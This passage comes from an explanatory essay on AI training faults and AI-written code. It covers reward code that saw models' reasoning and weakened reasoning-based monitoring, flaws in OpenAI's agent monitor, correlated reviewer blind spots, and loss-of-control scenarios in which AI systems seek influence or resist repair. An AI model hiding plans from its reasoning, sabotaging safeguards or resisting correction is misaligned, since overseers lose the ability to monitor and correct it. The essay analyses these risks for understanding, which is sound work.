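| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than the original 8% because it counts only episodes that Anthropic used for training. According to thezvi, all these figures are lower bounds. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more. According to a news story on Webull, an investment site, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

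The effect on the models is uncertain. The Alignment Forum article *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* drew the objection that reasoning should not affect rewards on these tasks, because the code only has to check whether the model finished the job. But Anthropic's April report says that the reward code sometimes included preference models, AI systems that score answers. These could easily give a lower score to an answer whose reasoning included a plan to cheat.

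thezvi reports that Anthropic came to believe the leaks had substantially damaged people's ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Mythos Preview did just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. This suggests that it was not hiding useful information in its choice of words, but the test would not reveal a habit of leaving out awkward plans.

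The Alignment Forum article estimates that a few hours of work could have exposed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If 8% of episodes have the fault, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty episode. The article also describes an earlier leak in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, which a check of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of finding. A better test for rare leaks is to alter only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the reward changes, which a computer could do for a very large number of episodes.

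Correcting the training code does not repair a model already trained with it, just as Debian's corrected package did not replace the weak keys. Developers may also use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could then inherit the same habits.

Developers can sometimes return to an earlier version of a model. thezvi describes a data set that Anthropic built to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. Each example included bad behaviour followed by an admission, and the model was supposed to learn only the admission. A bug gave both parts full weight, so the model learned the bad behaviour too. At that stage it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview to continue misbehaviour that somebody else had started. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the model had seen the data, and the final models were Fable 5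 and Mythos 5.

### Behaviour without a complete specification

The bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning broke a clear rule that the reasoning should be deleted only once. A programmer could test that rule by returning to an old session, sending two messages and checking that the reasoning from the first was still there for the second. Claude received the word limit as intended, so only a broad sample of tasks could show that the limit made its work worse.

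Sycophancy is even harder to specify. A nervous beginner sharing a first poem may need encouragement, while someone about to put their savings into a bad business plan needs a warning. The Model Spec can discourage flattery, but no document can list the right amount of praise for every conversation, and each evaluation covers only a sample of the situations people will bring to the model.

Finding out which change caused a problem also takes a lot of computing. An engineer can delete one line of a system prompt and rerun the tests, but removing one change from a model's training means training it again. Testing ten changes this way would require 11 models, one with all the changes and ten that each leave one out. This could still miss the cause, because if either of two changes is enough to make the model sycophantic, it will stay sycophantic when only one is removed, and both will look harmless.

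## Whether many small AI edits could lead to catastrophe

OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update in about a day because it still had the previous model. Some researchers worry about a future in which small changes add up to a failure that nobody can undo. Applied to coding agents, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents make a growing share of the changes to systems that matter.
2. Each change has to pass checks that mostly look at its local effect.
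3. Faults accumulate faster than people find them.
4. Some of these faults weaken safeguards, such as the tools that monitor AI models.
5. The resulting failure is too large or too fast to repair.

There is good evidence for the first two premises and mixed evidence for the third. Ordinary errors have weakened safeguards at AI companies, but it isn't clear that any of those errors came from agents' edits. The idea that a failure would be beyond repair is conjecture. This argument concerns only unintended faults, so it doesn't cover sabotage, in which an AI system weakens a safeguard on purpose.

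### Where the argument comes from

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and sets out an alternative, the accumulative view, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Researchers usually class these harms as ethical or social risks.

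The harms Kasirzadeh describes are much broader than software faults, so applying the idea to agents' edits extends it. The two views can also describe different stages of one disaster. For example, the threads of Flight 261's jackscrew wore away over more than two years, and then the plane was lost in a single flight.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, also doubts that failure will look like a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that AI will be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they can't. A company can count the tests that pass and the requests its agents complete, for example, but it can't easily measure whether its program will still be secure in five years.

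In Christiano's account, people at first notice the gap and respond with better measures and extra restrictions. As the system becomes more complex, this work becomes too hard for them, so they hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Eventually the many systems pursuing simple goals resist any large attempt at repair.

The first part of this story has some experimental support. When Chapados and colleagues asked agents to keep functions simple, most of them mainly split functions up. The last part is speculative. People have long relied on poor measures such as sales targets and exam results, and they can change a measure that produces bad results, but only after they see those results. Sycophancy was visible within days, but Debian's weak keys went unreported for twenty months.

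*Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (Maas, 2018) starts from Perrow's theory and argues that even narrow AI applications often form opaque, tightly coupled networks, where errors can spread before anyone detects them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) draws on the same theory and recommends that AI developers build a safety culture and several layers of defence. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) extends Leveson's system-wide view of safety to AI models and the people and institutions around them.

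Perrow's theory supports only part of the argument. It predicts that accidents will happen in certain systems, but not that they will be enormous. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, is not known to have killed anyone.

### How much code AI writes, and who checks it

AI developers report the highest shares of AI-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

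In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, published by OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe Codex use inside the company as nearly universal. They report that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that output may never have become part of a program.

The share of code written by AI is less certain elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured it across the industry. In a survey by Sonar, programmers and their managers estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

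*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This is only indirect evidence about AI edits, because a power company can use AI to forecast demand without letting an agent change its control software.

The evidence that checks are local comes mostly from the earlier cases and benchmarks. Human reviewers can look beyond the tests, but they are short of time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match.

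This result is partly reassuring. If reviewers had started to approve changes without reading them, we would expect shorter reviews with fewer comments. For now, reviewers seem to be holding back some of the extra changes, which also limits how fast new faults can reach users. But companies have a strong reason to remove a bottleneck. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge.

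Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The checks in use at the time missed all of them, so this would be a real gain. However, Anthropic presents these bugs as mistakes its engineers made, so the estimate does not show how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

### When copies of a model share a blind spot

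A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Errors are correlated when two reviewers tend to miss the same things, and copies of one model are an extreme case.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If three such reviewers made independent mistakes, all three would miss only 0.8% (0.2³), or 8 faults in 1,000. Now suppose they are copies of one model, and three-quarters of the faults each one misses are of a kind the model never detects. Those faults are 15% of the total, so at least 150 in 1,000 will get through however many copies review the code. If the same model also wrote the code, its faults may include more of the kind it never detects.

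*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer to questions they both got wrong. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of these questions, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A company that uses a second strong model to check the first may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

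*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

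Both studies used tasks other than code review. In a multiple-choice test, some wrong options tempt people as well as models. A few answer keys may also be wrong, so when good models agree on the right answer, the researchers would count it as a shared error. Programmers can also run code, and a failing test does not depend on what a model notices, although a test helps less if the same model wrote it from the same misunderstanding.

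There is much less evidence about agents that review one another's code. Opus 4.7 found the reasoning-deletion bug that Opus 4.6 missed, so even closely related models can differ in which bugs they find. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and it might overlook the same problems as the copy that did the work.

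Correlation also matters across organisations. Suppose 1,000 companies have agents write similar login code, with a 1% chance of a serious flaw in each. On average, ten companies will have the flaw. If the chances are independent, the number will almost certainly stay below 30. If every company uses the same model and it always makes the same choice, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, but only the second case allows one attack to hit every company. One advantage of the correlation is that once somebody finds the flaw, everyone else knows what to look for.

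### Whether faults build up

The risk depends on both how fast new faults enter the system and how long they last. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If each line is as likely to contain a fault as before, and the automated reviewer stops a third of the faults that would previously have got through, new faults would enter the system about 5.3 times as fast (8 × 2/3). The reviewer would have to stop seven-eighths of those faults, rather than a third, to bring the rate back to its old level.

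This probably overstates the increase. Anthropic says lines of code exaggerate the gain in real work, and some of the additional code is for exploratory tools. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. But if there is much more code, it will contain more faults even at equal quality.

Agents also speed up repair. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If faults arrived 5.3 times as often but agents cut the average time each one lasted to a tenth of what it was, the system would contain about half as many faults as before.

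In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding such flaws to patching them. To find out whether faults are building up, someone would have to measure how often new faults appear and how long they take to repair in the same system.

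The argument doesn't depend on the number of faults growing. If a system always contains ten unknown faults, one of them could still disable a safeguard when it is needed. A growing number makes this more likely.

### The code that trains and monitors models

A fault in an AI developer's own code could be unusually serious because it might change how the next model behaves and make that change harder to notice. Anthropic's training error exposed several models' reasoning to reward code, which may have weakened a method of monitoring them. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

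These are the closest examples to the fourth premise. Anthropic's case shows that an ordinary technical error can affect an important safeguard and last through several models. But the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitor are not evidence that later edits eroded it, because a safeguard can have flaws from the start.

Faster research leaves less time to find such errors before they matter. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and were confident that faster growth in computing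 power for training did not cause it.

The estimate rests partly on benchmark scores, which gave an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

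If research moves twice as fast, a training fault that takes six months to find will affect as much progress as one that took a year to find at the old pace. Developers could offset this by finding such faults twice as fast. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR could not report whether safety work was keeping up.

Anthropic describes a future in which models build their successors and today's rare misbehaviour compounds until people lose control. Whether it compounds depends on how much each generation adds and how much the developers remove. Suppose training each new model triples some kind of misbehaviour and checks then remove half of it. The misbehaviour grows by half each generation and is about 58 times as common after ten generations. If the checks remove three-quarters instead, it falls to about 6% of its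 original level over the same ten generations. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a future system.

METR did not think recent models had reached this point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz is far more worried. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) suggests that AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself, and that this would probably kill everyone if it happened so soon. That forecast is about losing control of AI in general, and accumulated faults are only one possible cause.

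### Failures that nobody could repair

None of the software failures in the earlier cases came close to being permanent. Cloudflare recovered in 25 minutes and Microsoft within a day. Engineers at both companies had working computers, electricity and communications, and could write a fix while the service was down.

An irreparable failure would probably also have to remove some of these means of recovery. Christiano's 2019 essay describes a "correlated automation failure", in which a war, cyberattack or natural disaster disrupts a few automated systems. Their failures expose other systems to unfamiliar conditions, causing those to fail too, and by then people can no longer manage without the automation. The scenario involves more than unintended faults, because some of the AI systems have also learned to seek influence.

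Christiano described a slower route in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated most work to a vast number of AI systems, they may have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop any attempt to reverse the change. In a milder version, the systems don't resist, but people still can't replace them. For example, a bank might find that its agents have made its payment software unreliable and that nobody on its staff understands the software well enough to replace it. This would be very costly for the bank, but it would threaten a whole country only if it happened to many institutions at once, which is why correlated errors matter so much to the argument.

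The good record so far is only limited evidence against such failures, because agents have been writing most of the code at some companies for only a short time. Microsoft's gateway fix also ran without trouble for more than three months before the conditions that exposed its flaw occurred together.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a broader reason to doubt the argument. They expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. (By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can absorb over time. The term is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents.) If they are right, hospitals and power companies will adopt agents slowly enough to learn from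 early failures. This is less reassuring about AI developers, who have adopted their own tools very quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This gap could delay AI running its own development, but it could also make agents' edits riskier in the meantime, because checking whether an edit passes a test is easy, while judging whether it weakens the whole system is often open-ended.

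They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It helps even when people can't predict which edit will cause trouble. Microsoft's plan to separate its gateways is one example, and keeping a manual way to dispatch ambulances would be another. Proofs like those for the 123 open-source libraries can rule out particular faults, and resilience limits the damage from the rest.

Resilience can erode too. Managers who want to save money are likely to cut backups that nobody uses, and staff forget how to do work that agents normally do. An organisation can measure some of this by running a drill in which people restore a failed system from backups with the agents switched off. If the job took two hours last year and takes two days this year, the organisation has become more dependent on its agents, even if it had no outages in between.
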